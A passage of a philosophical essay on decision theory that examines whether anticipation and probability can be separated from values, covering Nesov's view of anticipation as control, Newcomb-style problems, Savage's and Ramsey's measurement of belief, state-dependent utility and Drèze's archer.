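Slepnev summed up the first version of the view for Dai as the claim that particle physics is the way it is because we care only about worlds where it is that way. Nesov then made the correction explicit, admitting to having confused what we anticipate with what we care about. In Nesov's corrected view, we anticipate worlds with our particle physics but may well care about worlds without it. Anticipation is about what we can control, or at least what past generations in this world could control, not what we want to happen.

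Nesov compared anticipation to hunger. We can have accurate theories about when hunger comes and what relieves it, but none of them establishes what is good. A fasting monk and a glutton may be equally hungry and disagree about whether to eat. Similarly, two people could expect the same future and rank it differently. A related LessWrong post, *Anticipation vs Faith*, describes anticipation as a subroutine within the larger program by which people make decisions. Nesov went further and imagined a mind that hears all our theories of anticipation, sees no reason to care about them, and goes on optimising something else.

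The comparison with hunger works well for the feeling of anticipation but less well for its content, because an expectation can be mistaken in a way that hunger can't. A walker who expects a dry day and gets soaked was wrong about the weather, while a man who feels hungry an hour after lunch really is hungry.

Separating the two also raised the possibility, which Nesov called a crazy hypothesis, that people don't particularly care about this world, much as some people don't care whether a mind runs in a brain or a computer. If so, an artificial intelligence built to carry out human values might pursue them somewhere else in mathematics, and nothing would seem to happen here. Slepnev considered such a machine a failure and asked for one that "actually does stuff". Most of us would also feel cheated by it. These reactions suggest that our values are tied to the world we expect more closely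 than the argument requires.

### Causal, logical and acausal control

This view depends on what counts as control. Causal control is the familiar kind, in which an agent's action brings about an effect, as when opening an umbrella keeps the rain off. Logical control is broader and covers anything that depends on what the agent decides, including things its actions will never causally affect.

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* uses a puzzle called Newcomb's problem to explain how this could work. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Nesov's version, the agent is a program that returns 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both. The predictor uses another program, which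 may look nothing like the agent but always returns the same answer.

The whole situation, including the agent, is then one large program that takes no input. Its code completely determines its output, so it is hard to see what remains for the agent to control. Nesov's answer is that the agent does not know the output in advance. It can, however, prove two statements about it:

- If the agent returns 1, the outcome is $1,000,000.
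- If the agent returns 2, the outcome is $1,000.

The agent compares the amounts and returns 1. The second statement is then true only because its first half is false, which makes any "if" statement true in logic. Before deciding, the agent could not tell which statement would have the false first half, so both seemed to describe possible worlds. Its decision determined its own answer, and with it the predictor's answer and the contents of the box.

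An agent that looked only at its own place in the program would wrongly treat the prediction as fixed. It would take both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is worth having whatever the closed box contains, and would end up with only $1,000. Nesov therefore wanted agents to work out for themselves what depends on their decisions, without relying on a list of control variables written into the problem. Nesov called this "ambient control" because the agent may control its environment from anywhere in it.

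Nesov uses "acausal control" to mean logical control of one possible world from another. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent gets the reward in the tails world because it would pay after heads, even though neither world causally affects the other.

Slepnev objected that he did anticipate acausal control to some degree. He gave the example of bullies, who may leave you alone if they can predict that you will do as much damage as possible when attacked, however much it hurts you. Nesov answered that this was logical control within a single world, where the threat works because the bully can foresee the response. Slepnev accepted the point and said he had been using "acausal" loosely for any winning behaviour that a narrow causal theory fails to recommend. Nesov admitted that the terminology was mostly his own attempt at a standard.

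Dai returned to the bully nine years later and argued that the advice was bad anyway. A bully can't read anybody's source code and isn't very good at predicting people. Resolving to do maximum damage therefore barely changes the bully's prediction, while carrying it out has serious consequences, such as arrest or retaliation.

Nesov thought that people may care about acausal control without anticipating it, because evolution in our world could not favour expecting its benefits. If an ancestor did something that benefited creatures in another possible world, those creatures might have flourished, but the ancestor would have left no extra descendants here. A person who pays in counterfactual mugging therefore expects to go home $100 poorer, but she can still think the payment was worth it because she values what happens in the tails world.

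The bully case is different. If a reputation for fighting back kept an ancestor safe, the benefit came in the ancestor's own world, so evolution could favour whatever produced it. Because evolution works through causes, it rules out expecting benefits in other worlds, but not some instinctive feel for logical control among neighbours who are good at predicting each other.

Logical control also extends to things that are hardly worlds at all. One commenter noted that whether he has an odd or even number of eyes open is a mathematical function of him, but he wouldn't normally say that he controls it. If a lamp lit up whenever the number was odd, he would say that he controlled the lamp. Nesov replied that a notion of control is meant to present the consequences of a decision so that the agent's preferences can rank them. If someone values an abstraction, then control has to cover abstractions.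 Control therefore depends partly on values, at least in practice, because an agent has no reason to work out its effects on things it doesn't care about.

### Where planning time should go

Nesov later proposed a more exact account, while remarking that it is unclear what anticipation amounts to in an updateless theory. For each observation it might receive, an agent adds up the measure of the possible worlds it expects it could control after receiving that observation. Measure is a weighting over worlds that adds up like probability. The total indicates how important it is to decide well after that observation, so the agent can use the totals to divide its planning time beforehand.

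Suppose a ferry captain will hear a forecast in the morning and has an hour tonight to plan. She gives a prior weight of 0.5 to worlds with a calm forecast, 0.3 to fog and 0.2 to a storm. In calm weather or fog, she decides whether and how to sail. In three quarters of the storm worlds, the harbour authority closes the port and her ferry stays tied up whatever she decides. The storm worlds she can affect therefore have a weight of 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. The three controllable weights total 0.85, and the last column shows the hour divided in proportion to them.

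| Forecast | Weight of worlds | Weight she can affect | Minutes by all worlds | Minutes by controllable worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30 | 35 |
| Fog | 0.30 | 0.30 | 18 | 21 |
| Storm | 0.20 | 0.05 | 12 | 4 |

It makes sense for her to spend less time planning for storms, since most of that planning would be wasted. But she should still expect to hear a storm forecast one morning in five. If she had to bet on what the radio will announce, 0.2 would be the right figure, and 0.05 divided by 0.85, or about 0.06, would be badly wrong. It therefore seems that she should use Nesov's quantity to decide how to divide her effort and the ordinary weight to predict what she will hear.

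Anticipation and control differ even more in counterfactual mugging. An agent that sees heads can affect the heads world, by keeping or losing $100, and the tails world, through the predictor. Each world has a weight of ½, so the controllable total for seeing heads is 1. An agent that sees tails has nothing to decide, so the total for seeing tails is 0. It would be very odd for the agent to fully anticipate heads when the coin is fair. Counting only causal control would reduce the total for heads to ½ and leave the total for tails at 0, which is still not what anyone should expect from a fair coin. The totals also need not add up to 1, since an agent might control the same world from two different observations.

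How the captain should spend her hour also depends on what is at stake. Suppose good planning would gain her 1 unit of utility in calm weather, 10 in fog, and 100 in those storms where the port stays open. Multiplying by the controllable weights gives 0.5, 3 and 5, so planning for the storm is now the best use of her hour. Control narrows down the worlds worth planning for, but she needs her preferences to choose between them. Anticipation can therefore be a complete guide to planning effort only if it includes those preferences.

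Richard Hollerith had made a similar proposal on LessWrong, which he called the "relevancy razor". It says that you need not think about any possible world in which your present self cannot affect reality, and that the more you can affect a world, the more attention you should pay to it. Hollerith offered it to someone who wondered how to tell an orderly universe from a chaotic one without relying on anticipated experience. Under this rule, it is safe to assume that the universe is orderly, because no plan would work in a chaotic one. This is sound advice for making plans, but it is not evidence that the universe is orderly, since the failure of plans in a chaotic universe does not make such a universe less likely. Hollerith kept probability as a separate reason for paying attention to a world, which avoids the problem with the captain's radio.

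Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* explains anticipation as a wager of time, which also connects it with effort. On this account, being surprised means losing the wager by landing in a situation for which you made no plans. Matolcsi and Nesov would both tell the captain to think ahead where it is likely to help. But Nesov starts from a measure over worlds and asks which part of it the agent can control, while Matolcsi starts from the bets and doubts that a general notion of probability underlies them.

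Matolcsi's view of surprise has trouble explaining reactions to events that call for no plans. A family might spend an evening rehearsing for a fire and then sleep soundly until morning. They prepared for something that didn't happen, so they have lost their wager, but the quiet night doesn't surprise them. Someone idly tossing a coin, however, would be astonished to see it land on its edge, although no plan of hers depended on it. Surprise seems to depend on how likely she thought the event was.

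### Whether the account assumes what it explains

Slepnev's main objection was that if probability is a preference, it is unclear how plants came to have it. Rabbits are not very clever and plants have no brains, he observed, but their bodies are built as if to make some outcomes likelier than others, in perfect agreement with our idea of probability. Nesov replied that living things share this trait because they all evolved under the same physics and the same measure of expected outcomes. Slepnev answered that anyone who believes in such a measure has no puzzle left to solve, whereas Dai's view was meant to do without one.

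Slepnev sharpened the objection with quantum mechanics. The equations that govern the universe's quantum state don't include the Born rule, which physicists use only to predict what somebody will observe. So he asked whether the same quantum state also contains humanoids who ignore the rule and can quickly solve problems that are extremely hard for us. Such a creature might guess an answer at random, guessing differently on each branch, and count only the branches where it guessed right, so that by its own weighting it would nearly always succeed.

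Nesov replied that the measure is already part of the question. When people talk about "our universe", they mean the quantum state together with the weights that make physics predictive. Under other weights there might be elves, but they would not be in our universe in the usual sense. Nesov compared this to asking what 2 + 2 is. The answer is 4 because we assume the usual laws of arithmetic when we ask, and other laws could give another answer. Nesov also compared asking why we find ourselves under these weights to asking why I am a human and not a dolphin.

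Slepnev found this circular unless someone could show that the Born rule is special, and he suggested a way to do so. In his example, a computer on a table is stable under the Born rule, meaning that it carries out its next few steps correctly in most of its near future, weighted by the squares of the amplitudes. If the weights were the sizes of the amplitudes without squaring, it might break down in most of its future. A program on this computer that assumed it would keep running properly could then conclude that futures with more Born weight are likelier. This would give the rule a basis in the physical stability of thinking things. Slepnev noticed that the idea covers only the inside of the computer and not the world outside. He was about 70% confident that this line of inquiry would fail, because he expected other weightings to give worlds that look just as stable.

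Another participant relied on mangled worlds, a speculative version of quantum mechanics in which branches of very low weight get destroyed. On this version, someone who cared about branches according to a very different measure would soon have no branches left on which her decisions worked as intended. Nesov again answered "So what?", since not everyone has to care about what happens in this world, and an agent doesn't have to exist in a world to influence it. This is consistent as a point about preference, but it doesn't help with anticipation. If physics destroys the branches an agent weights most, that would be the sort of independent reason for the Born rule that Slepnev wanted.

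The circularity objection therefore succeeds against part of Nesov's account. Given a measure, evolution can explain why creatures have expectations that match it, much as snow explains why Arctic hares turn white. But this doesn't explain the measure itself, just as studying hares doesn't explain the snow. Nesov's argument explains why our expectations fit our world, but adds little to what Dai said about why this measure is the right one.

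### Felt anticipation and what one ought to expect

Slepnev also asked where the prior is located. If it is part of a person's mental software, he could not see how a small brain could hold beliefs about every elementary particle, or why such a prior would have evolved when robots work with ordinary programs. He also asked which part of his mind he should adjust to win the lottery. If the prior is something universal outside the mind, he suspected that it was the old idea of "reality fluid" under a new name.

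Nesov responded by distinguishing the anticipation people feel from normative anticipation, which is what they ought to expect. In his view, the prior, and with it our notion of reality, belongs to normative anticipation. Reality is roughly what an ideal reasoner would conclude from everything humans know and have observed. People don't have this standard written out in their heads, just as they don't have a complete statement of morality. They can only learn more about it, and their everyday models of tables and particles reflect their uncertainty about what it implies.

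This addresses the problem of the small brain, because rules can settle more answers than a brain can hold. A child who has learned to add, for example, can be right or wrong about sums that nobody has ever worked out. This also addresses the lottery problem, because someone who tampers with her brain until she feels sure of winning changes her feelings but not what she should expect.

However, the distinction weakens the connection with evolution. Natural selection can explain why people feel the expectations they do, but it can't by itself explain why they ought to expect one thing over another. Nesov's comparison with hunger was about the feeling, so a nutritionist's account of what the body needs would be a better parallel for normative anticipation. A contributor to a related discussion made nearly the same distinction, calling anticipation a loose heuristic that observations update,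 and probability a part of the correct standard for decisions, which observations don't change.

The charge that this view renames reality fluid is harder to answer. Slepnev pointed out that when people flip coins, they see fairly stable frequencies instead of chaos. Nesov agreed that other versions of us have seen chaos, but held that they matter little to decisions because their measure is so small and we are much more probable. He conceded that this justification is circular, since the prior that makes orderly observations probable also explains why we have them.

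Slepnev twice asked how this view differs from believing in reality fluid. Nesov answered that it explains reality through the heuristics people use in decisions, and compared it to saying that a Boeing 747 consists of atoms, which is true and makes the aircraft a little less mysterious without describing any of its systems. Reality fluid would be a substance that exists whatever anyone ought to think, while Nesov's measure is a standard for thinking. But the objection still applies, because the standard must also make orderly histories count for more than chaotic ones, and Nesov gave no independent reason why it should. Nesov also left open how observations give us knowledge, a problem that updateless decision theory had avoided by not treating observations as knowledge.

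### Expecting an eclipse

Eclipses seem to be a clear counterexample to the claim that anticipation is about what we can control, since astronomers can predict them to the second but nobody can change them.

Nesov has a good reply, because his proposal adds up whole worlds rather than individual events. A woman who can't prevent an eclipse can still buy dark glasses and travel to where the sky will be clear. Many things in the worlds with an eclipse depend on her, and she needs to know about the eclipse to decide well. The same is true of most of what people predict but can't change, including the rain that made the walker take her umbrella.

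This reply is harder to give for someone who can affect nothing. Suppose, for example, that a passenger is locked in a capsule with no controls and no way to send a message. In a minute, a green or red light will come on, and nine in ten such capsules show green. As far as she knows, she can't affect anything after either light, so the controllable measure is 0 for both. Yet she would be right to expect green and to be more surprised by red.

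Control can also vary while the expectation stays the same. Hieronymi (2026) points out in *Prediction and Decision* that predicting you will lose a match differs from deciding to throw it. In both cases you in some sense expect the same future, in which you lose, but you settle the result only if you decide to throw the match.

Nesov's wording in the correction suggests a reply, since it tied anticipation to control as evolution could detect it in the past. Our ancestors could usually do something about what was coming, and a general ability to predict was presumably easier to evolve than a separate one for each kind of useful event. The passenger has inherited that ability, and it keeps working in the capsule, just as eyes that evolved to help animals act also let us see stars we cannot move. On this reading, control explains why people anticipate anything at all, but it does not determine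 what they should anticipate in a particular case.

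## The view that beliefs and values are separate, and what it must assume

The passenger in the capsule expects a green light although she cannot affect it, and she would expect it just as strongly if she hoped for red. Cases like hers make it natural to treat beliefs and values as separate.

### What evidence can correct

Evidence bears on beliefs differently than on values. If the passenger found a logbook recording that only half of the last thousand capsules had shown green, she should lower her probability of green from 0.9. Nothing in the logbook could show that she was wrong to hope for red. Experience does change what people want, and someone who tries an oyster may never want another. But often that person has only learned what oysters taste like, and still likes pleasant food as much as before.

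Beliefs can also be scored against what happens. A common method gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose nine of ten capsules show green. Someone who said 0.9 each time gets a penalty of 0.01 nine times and 0.81 once, an average of 0.09, while someone who said 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. No similar record could show that hoping for green was better than hoping for red.

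People can also take on each other's beliefs without taking on each other's values, and anyone who takes professional advice relies on this. Baccelli imagines a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She may want his estimate of her chances to decide whether to have the operation. Two patients who accept the same estimate might decide differently, because one can tolerate her illness and the other can't. If the estimate depended partly on how much Mr Smith would miss his wife, it would be much less useful to her.

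This is a good reason to think that beliefs and values differ, but it doesn't give us a way to infer what someone believes from what she does. Many economists want such a method because they distrust explanations that nobody can check. Machina gives the example of explaining someone's purchases of bananas by an "appetite for fruit", which we couldn't look for even by opening up the brain. Another advantage of inferring beliefs from bets is that the person is prepared to act on them.

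### How Ramsey and Savage measured belief

*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes the simplest method of inferring a person's probabilities from his choices. If John gives Donald Trump's re-election a probability of 0.25, he should pay no more than $25 for a bet that returns $100 if it happens. He needn't know his probability, since we can infer it from the most he will pay. But this assumes that every dollar matters equally to him. If $25 were his food money for the week, he might refuse to pay it even for a much better chance of winning.

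Ramsey avoided this problem in 1926 by measuring values first and beliefs afterwards. In outline, his method works like this:

1. Find an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a stranger's coin lands heads. Ramsey called such events ethically neutral.
2. Offer her a holiday on one side of the coin and a pen on the other. If she prefers the holiday to the pen but doesn't mind which side brings which, give heads a probability of ½.
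3. Give the holiday a utility of 100 and the pen a utility of 0. Anything she finds exactly as good as this even chance has a utility of 50. An even chance of that prize or the pen then identifies a prize worth 25, and so on.
4. Offer her the holiday if it rains and the pen if it doesn't. If she finds this exactly as good as a prize worth 25, her probability of rain is 0.25, because 0.25 × 100 = 25.

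Savage began with beliefs instead. If someone would rather win $100 on rain than $100 on a certain horse, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. We can turn such preferences into numbers by comparing rain with ten tosses of a coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose she is equally willing to bet on any one of these sequences. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on a set of 614 sequences, but prefers betting on a set of 615 to betting on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses would make the figure more precise.

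Savage's axioms make these comparisons consistent. One of them, close to the Independence axiom that Dai discussed, says that a choice between two acts depends only on the events in which they differ. Two others limit how events can affect the value of prizes:

- The third axiom, P3, says that if someone prefers one prize to another, she also prefers it within every event that matters to her choices.
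- The fourth axiom, P4, says that which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. If she prefers rain to the horse for $100, she must also prefer it for $10.

Economists often say these axioms make utility independent of the event, but the axioms don't quite imply that a prize is worth the same in every event. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's result gives a unique probability only if we assume this as well.

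### The husband who bets on his wife's life

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, raised this problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. The letter introduced the example of Mr Smith, a man betting on whether his sick wife will survive.

Suppose he thinks Mrs Smith has an even chance of surviving the operation, but a dollar is worth 4 units of utility to him if she lives and only 1 if she dies, because he would enjoy so little without her. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is then worth 0.5 × 4 × 100 = 200 units to him, and a bet that pays $400 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 1 × 400 = 200, so he is indifferent between them. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to him will conclude that he thinks survival is four times as likely as death, a probability of 0.8. If Mrs Smith relied on this figure, she would be far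 too confident of surviving.

Paying him by a scoring rule wouldn't help. Suppose he loses $100 times the squared error of his forecast. If he honestly says 0.5, his expected loss of utility is 0.5 × 4 × 25 + 0.5 × 1 × 25 = 62.5. If he says 0.8, he loses $4 if she lives and $64 if she dies, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 × 64 = 40. This is the smallest expected loss he can get, so he will say 0.8. The rule encourages honesty only if a dollar matters equally to him whether she lives or dies. A long record could still show that a surgeon who keeps saying 0.8 is wrong, if only half the patients survive.

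P3 and P4 do rule out some husbands' preferences. Baccelli describes a husband who would become cautious if his wife died, so that $x would be worth √x to him if she died and x if she lived. He again thinks she has an even chance of living. He can bet that she dies, or he can bet that she lives and that he also wins a one-in-five draw, a combined probability of 0.1. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the prize is $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. His preference between the bets reverses when only the prize changes, which violates P4.

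Another husband in Baccelli's examples would turn to prayer and want to be rid of money if his wife died. He violates P3, since he prefers more money to less if she lives but less to more if she dies. He would rather have a bet that pays a dollar if something impossible happens than one that pays a dollar if she dies, so judging by his bets, he seems to think her death is less likely than an impossible event.

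The husband with the fourfold difference violates neither axiom, because he always wants more money and his attitude to risk is the same whatever happens. This makes his case more troubling for Savage, whose method gives a definite answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

Savage replied that Aumann had described the prizes badly. Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead", not between sums of money. These are different prizes, so it isn't odd that he values them differently.

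That is a sensible description of what Mr Smith cares about, but it makes his beliefs harder to measure. Savage's method requires an act that yields the same prize in every event. One such act would now have to give Mr Smith $50 and a living wife even if the operation killed her. Baccelli also objects that the reply makes P3 and P4 impossible to violate, because no two events would share a prize. Savage had presented P3 and P4 as conditions that preferences might or might not meet, and insurers have good reason to ask whether money is worth less to people when they are ill.

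Ramsey's method has the same weakness. A person may not care whether a coin lands heads but still value the same prize differently depending on how it lands. If so, her indifference between betting on heads and betting on tails doesn't show that she gives heads a probability of ½.

### How far choices leave probability open

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the difficulty can arise without grief or any other unusual feeling. Baccelli's version of their argument needs only a second currency. Suppose a franc will be worth one dollar if a certain event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't, so her bets in dollars imply that the event has a probability of ½. Because a franc will be worth twice as much if the event doesn't happen, she is also indifferent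 between winning two francs if it happens and one franc if it doesn't. Her bets in francs imply a probability of ⅓.

Both sets of bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The probability inferred from her dollar bets is right if a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, and the one inferred from her franc bets is right if a franc is. The dollar and the franc can't both keep the same value, and her choices don't show which one does, if either. We can learn for certain only that some events have a positive probability for her. An event that seems to have zero probability may instead be one after which no winnings would matter to her, like the victory that the election expert dreaded.

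*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) explains why watching people learn doesn't settle the question, even though evidence is supposed to act on beliefs alone. Suppose Mr Smith sees a test result that is twice as likely if his wife will live. His odds on her survival rise from even to 2 to 1. The observer, who had mistakenly put Mr Smith's odds at 4 to 1, now puts them at 8 to 1. On either account, Mr Smith should now want $800 if she dies in place of $100 if she lives, so the mistaken account of his beliefs predicts how he will respond to evidence just as well as the true one.

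One solution is to ask Mr Smith about imaginary cases with fixed chances. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a method of this kind in 1983. Suppose Mr Smith imagines that his wife's chance of survival is exactly 0.5, and says he would still want $400 if she died in place of $100 if she lived. Since the odds in this case are even, the difference must come from what money is worth to him in each outcome. His real bets have the same ratio of 4 to 1, so his real odds must also be even. If he had believed that her survival was four times as likely as her death, and had valued money equally in both cases, he would have asked for only $100 in the imaginary case.

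The method relies on a stated chance that the experimenter is free to pick. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* concludes that the 1983 axioms therefore don't guarantee a unique probability. Mr Smith might value money in different proportions if we told him the chance was 0.9, and a single imaginary case can't rule that out. The same article finds that an earlier system, from Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), can be developed to give a unique probability. In that system, Mr Smith ranks outcomes under many different stated chances, so a single scale of utility has to fit all of them.

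As Baccelli points out, this uniqueness requires Mr Smith to compare an imaginary case in which his wife has a 0.5 chance of surviving with one in which she has a 0.9 chance. Nobody ever faces that choice, because people can't choose their beliefs, so the method depends on what he says he would prefer. This seems acceptable if we only want to know what he believes, but not if the aim was to do without such reports. The method also can't fully measure the beliefs of a man to whom nothing would matter after his wife's death. It can show that he ignores bets on her death because he wouldn't care about the winnings, but not how likely he thinks her death is.

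### Drèze's archer

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for the missing information in choices themselves. Savage's theory is usually taken to assume that the agent's actions don't affect which event occurs, an assumption that Richard Jeffrey's later theory drops. Drèze gave the example of an archer who is offered $100 for missing a target. The archer may accept because he doubts his aim, or because he intends to miss. Economists call the second possibility moral hazard and usually try to exclude it, but Drèze (1987), in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*, used it to separate beliefs from values.

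Suppose that on a windy day the archer hits the target with probability 0.6 if he aims at it and 0.1 if he aims to one side. Missing also makes him enjoy money less, so a dollar is worth 2 units of utility to him after a hit and 1 after a miss. The observer knows none of this and can't see where he aims. The table gives the archer's expected utility.

| Bet | Aiming at the target | Aiming to one side |
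|---|---|---|
| $100 for a hit, nothing for a miss | 120 | 20 |
| Nothing for a hit, $100 for a miss | 40 | 90 |
| $100 for a hit, $200 for a miss | 200 | 200 |

Suppose a coin decides which of the first two bets applies. If the archer hears the result before he shoots, he can aim accordingly, and his expected utility is (120 + 90)/2 = 105. If he hears it only afterwards, his best option is to aim at the target, which has an expected utility of (120 + 40)/2 = 80. He therefore prefers to hear early. Someone who couldn't affect the shot would have no reason to care when they heard the result, so the archer's preference is a sign that he can affect it.

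Early news is useless when both bets call for the same aim, so the observer can find the prizes at which the archer changes his aim by trying many pairs of bets. If a hit pays $100, he changes when a miss pays $200, and if a hit pays $200, he changes when a miss pays $400. At these points, hitting and missing are equally good to him. An extra $100 for a hit balances an extra $200 for a miss, so a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a hit as after a miss. If he also took pride in hitting the target, he would change his aim at different prizes, but a dollar would still be worth twice as much to him after a hit.

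Small changes to his bets then reveal his beliefs. While the prize for a hit is large enough that he aims at the target, he will exchange $1 on a hit for $3 on a miss. His odds of hitting, multiplied by 2, must therefore equal 3, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the probability is 0.6. While the prize for a miss is large enough that he aims to one side, he will exchange $9 on a hit for $2 on a miss, which gives odds of 1 to 9 and a probability of 0.1.

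An observer who assumed that money was always worth the same to the archer would infer probabilities of 0.75 and about 0.18. But an archer with those probabilities would change his aim when the two prizes were equal, and this one doesn't. The observer could therefore tell that the assumption was wrong, which ordinary bets would not reveal.

### What influence leaves unsettled

The most obvious limit is that people can't influence most of the things they have beliefs about. Drèze accepted that the method is no use for the weather or the state of the economy. It also doesn't help with Mr Smith if another surgeon is operating and he can only wait.

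It can also fail when the agent has plenty of influence. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives a counterexample with three possible events, two of which are equally likely whatever the agent does. For example, the archer's target could be divided into left and right halves. His aim changes his chance of hitting the target, but he thinks the arrow is equally likely to hit either half wherever he aims.

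| Aim | Left half | Right half | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the target, by his real beliefs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| At the target, by a rival account | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| To one side, by his real beliefs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| To one side, by a rival account | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.90 |

On the rival account, he thinks the right half three times as likely as the left but values money only a third as much there. This account fits every choice he makes, even though he can change the probability of all three results. Drèze's method works fully only if the agent can vary the probabilities in enough independent ways, which means there must be as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are events.

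The method also assumes that no way of influencing the result is more burdensome or unpleasant than another. The prizes at which an archer changes his aim would be different if he were ashamed to miss on purpose. Karni has developed theories that allow for such differences, but they require the observer to see what the agent does.

Baccelli's more philosophical objection is that the method measures the wrong beliefs. It measures the archer's probability of hitting the target if he aims at it, 0.6, and if he doesn't, 0.1. It doesn't give his overall probability of hitting, because that also depends on whether he expects to aim at the target, and some philosophers deny that people can bet on their own acts at all. Baccelli concludes that the method replaces one identification problem with another.

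How much this objection matters depends on why someone wants the probability. A team captain choosing an archer wants to know how often he hits when he tries, so 0.6 is the right figure. A patient may want to know how likely a surgeon is to succeed when doing their best. The objection is more serious when someone wants a forecast that doesn't depend on what the forecaster does.

The observer also may not have detected influence at all. An optimist who can't affect the shot, but judges each bet by the most favourable of several probabilities, would make the same bets as the archer. She would use a probability of 0.6 for a hit in the first bet in the table, and 0.1 in the second. Baccelli proves that betting behaviour can't distinguish this kind of optimism from the simplest kind of moral hazard.

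Nesov held that we anticipate what we can control, or what our ancestors could. For Drèze, control matters for a different reason: it lets other people tell our beliefs from our values. The passenger in the capsule can't affect the lights, so we couldn't work out her probability from her bets, but she still expects green. In 1961 Drèze went further and wrote that the probability of an event can be defined precisely only when the decision-maker chooses it. Taken literally, this would mean that none of us has a precise probability for rain. Unless probabilities only describe our choices, it is more plausible that we have one but our bets don't show what it is.

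### Recent assessments

In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli argues that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs even when the agent has no influence. For example, a cautious woman might be unsure whether the chance of rain is 0.3 or 0.6, and judge every bet by whichever figure is worse for her. She would use 0.3 for a bet that pays if it rains and 0.6 for one that pays if it stays dry. Like the archer, she switches from one probability to the other when a bet's prizes for rain and dry weather are equally good to her. An observer who finds that point can learn what money is worth to her in each kind of weather.

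This doesn't work for people who maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities, because they have no point at which they switch. Many philosophers and economists regard such people as the model of rationality, so it is awkward that we can't recover their beliefs. The cautious woman's beliefs are not entirely clear either, because her range of 0.3 to 0.6 may reflect how little she knows about the weather, how much she dislikes uncertainty, or both.

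The result also requires her utilities not to vary with the bet she takes. This assumption is weaker than Savage's, but choices can't confirm it either. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, considers that utility might also depend on the act, and concludes that the standard axioms don't provide a satisfactory way to measure probability from behaviour.

Some philosophers respond that the separation between beliefs and values never depended on bets. Meacham and Weisberg argue that we can't learn what degrees of belief are from theorems like Savage's, and that decision theory needs a firmer foundation. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two accounts of a person can fit all the same preferences and still differ psychologically, for example by assigning her very different degrees of belief. On this view, Mr Smith has a degree of belief of 0.5 and not 0.8, even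 if no bet could show it. Mrs Smith would probably learn more by asking her husband what he thinks than by studying his bets, though his strong desire for her to live might keep him from answering candidly.

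## The view that choices reveal only a mixture of probability and utility

Savage could infer Mr Smith's beliefs from his bets only by assuming that some prize was worth the same to Mr Smith whatever happened. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a theory that needs neither bets nor such a prize. An agent in this theory ranks the things that might be true in order of preference. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that even a complete ranking usually fits many different sets of probabilities, each with its own set of values.

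### Ranking what might be true

Jeffrey's theory treats beliefs and desires as attitudes to the same things, namely propositions such as "it will rain" or "I will take my umbrella". Each proposition A has a probability, P(A), and a desirability, V(A). Jeffrey interpreted desirability as news value, or how glad or sorry the agent would be to learn that A is true. If A could be true in several ways that exclude each other, its desirability is an average over them:

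V(A) = P(A1 | A) × V(A1) + P(A2 | A) × V(A2) + …

Here P(A1 | A) is the probability of A1 given that A is true.

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) illustrates this with Savage's example of a final outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. Suppose the swimmer thinks she has a 10% chance of getting cramp, and values a swim without cramp at 10 and a swim with cramp at −20. The swim is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But the −20 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. Bolker's proof assumes that every proposition can be divided further in this way, so we never reach an outcome whose value is independent of probabilities.

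In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use this feature to model people who are still working out what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. "We divide the orange" looks like a single outcome until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

Jeffrey's ranking contains more information than choices between acts. The two walkers in the umbrella table always make the same choice, but they would welcome different news. The walker who thinks rain likely values carrying an umbrella at 5 in any weather, so she doesn't mind which weather she hears about. The walker who thinks rain unlikely values carrying it at 30 in rain and 5 in dry weather, so she would much rather hear that she will carry it in rain. We can therefore tell them apart, but only by asking about the weather, which neither can choose.

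An agent may prefer to hear that she will do one thing when she should do another. Broome discusses a dilemma in which you and your twin, who thinks much as you do, must each act nicely or nastily. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will do the same as you. The news that you will be nice is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the news that you will be nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But you can't influence your twin, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty. Most people conclude that a selfish person should be nasty. Broome defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good things are, whatever its faults as an account of what to do. On that reading, we can't always learn how someone ranks things by watching what she chooses.

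### What Bolker proved

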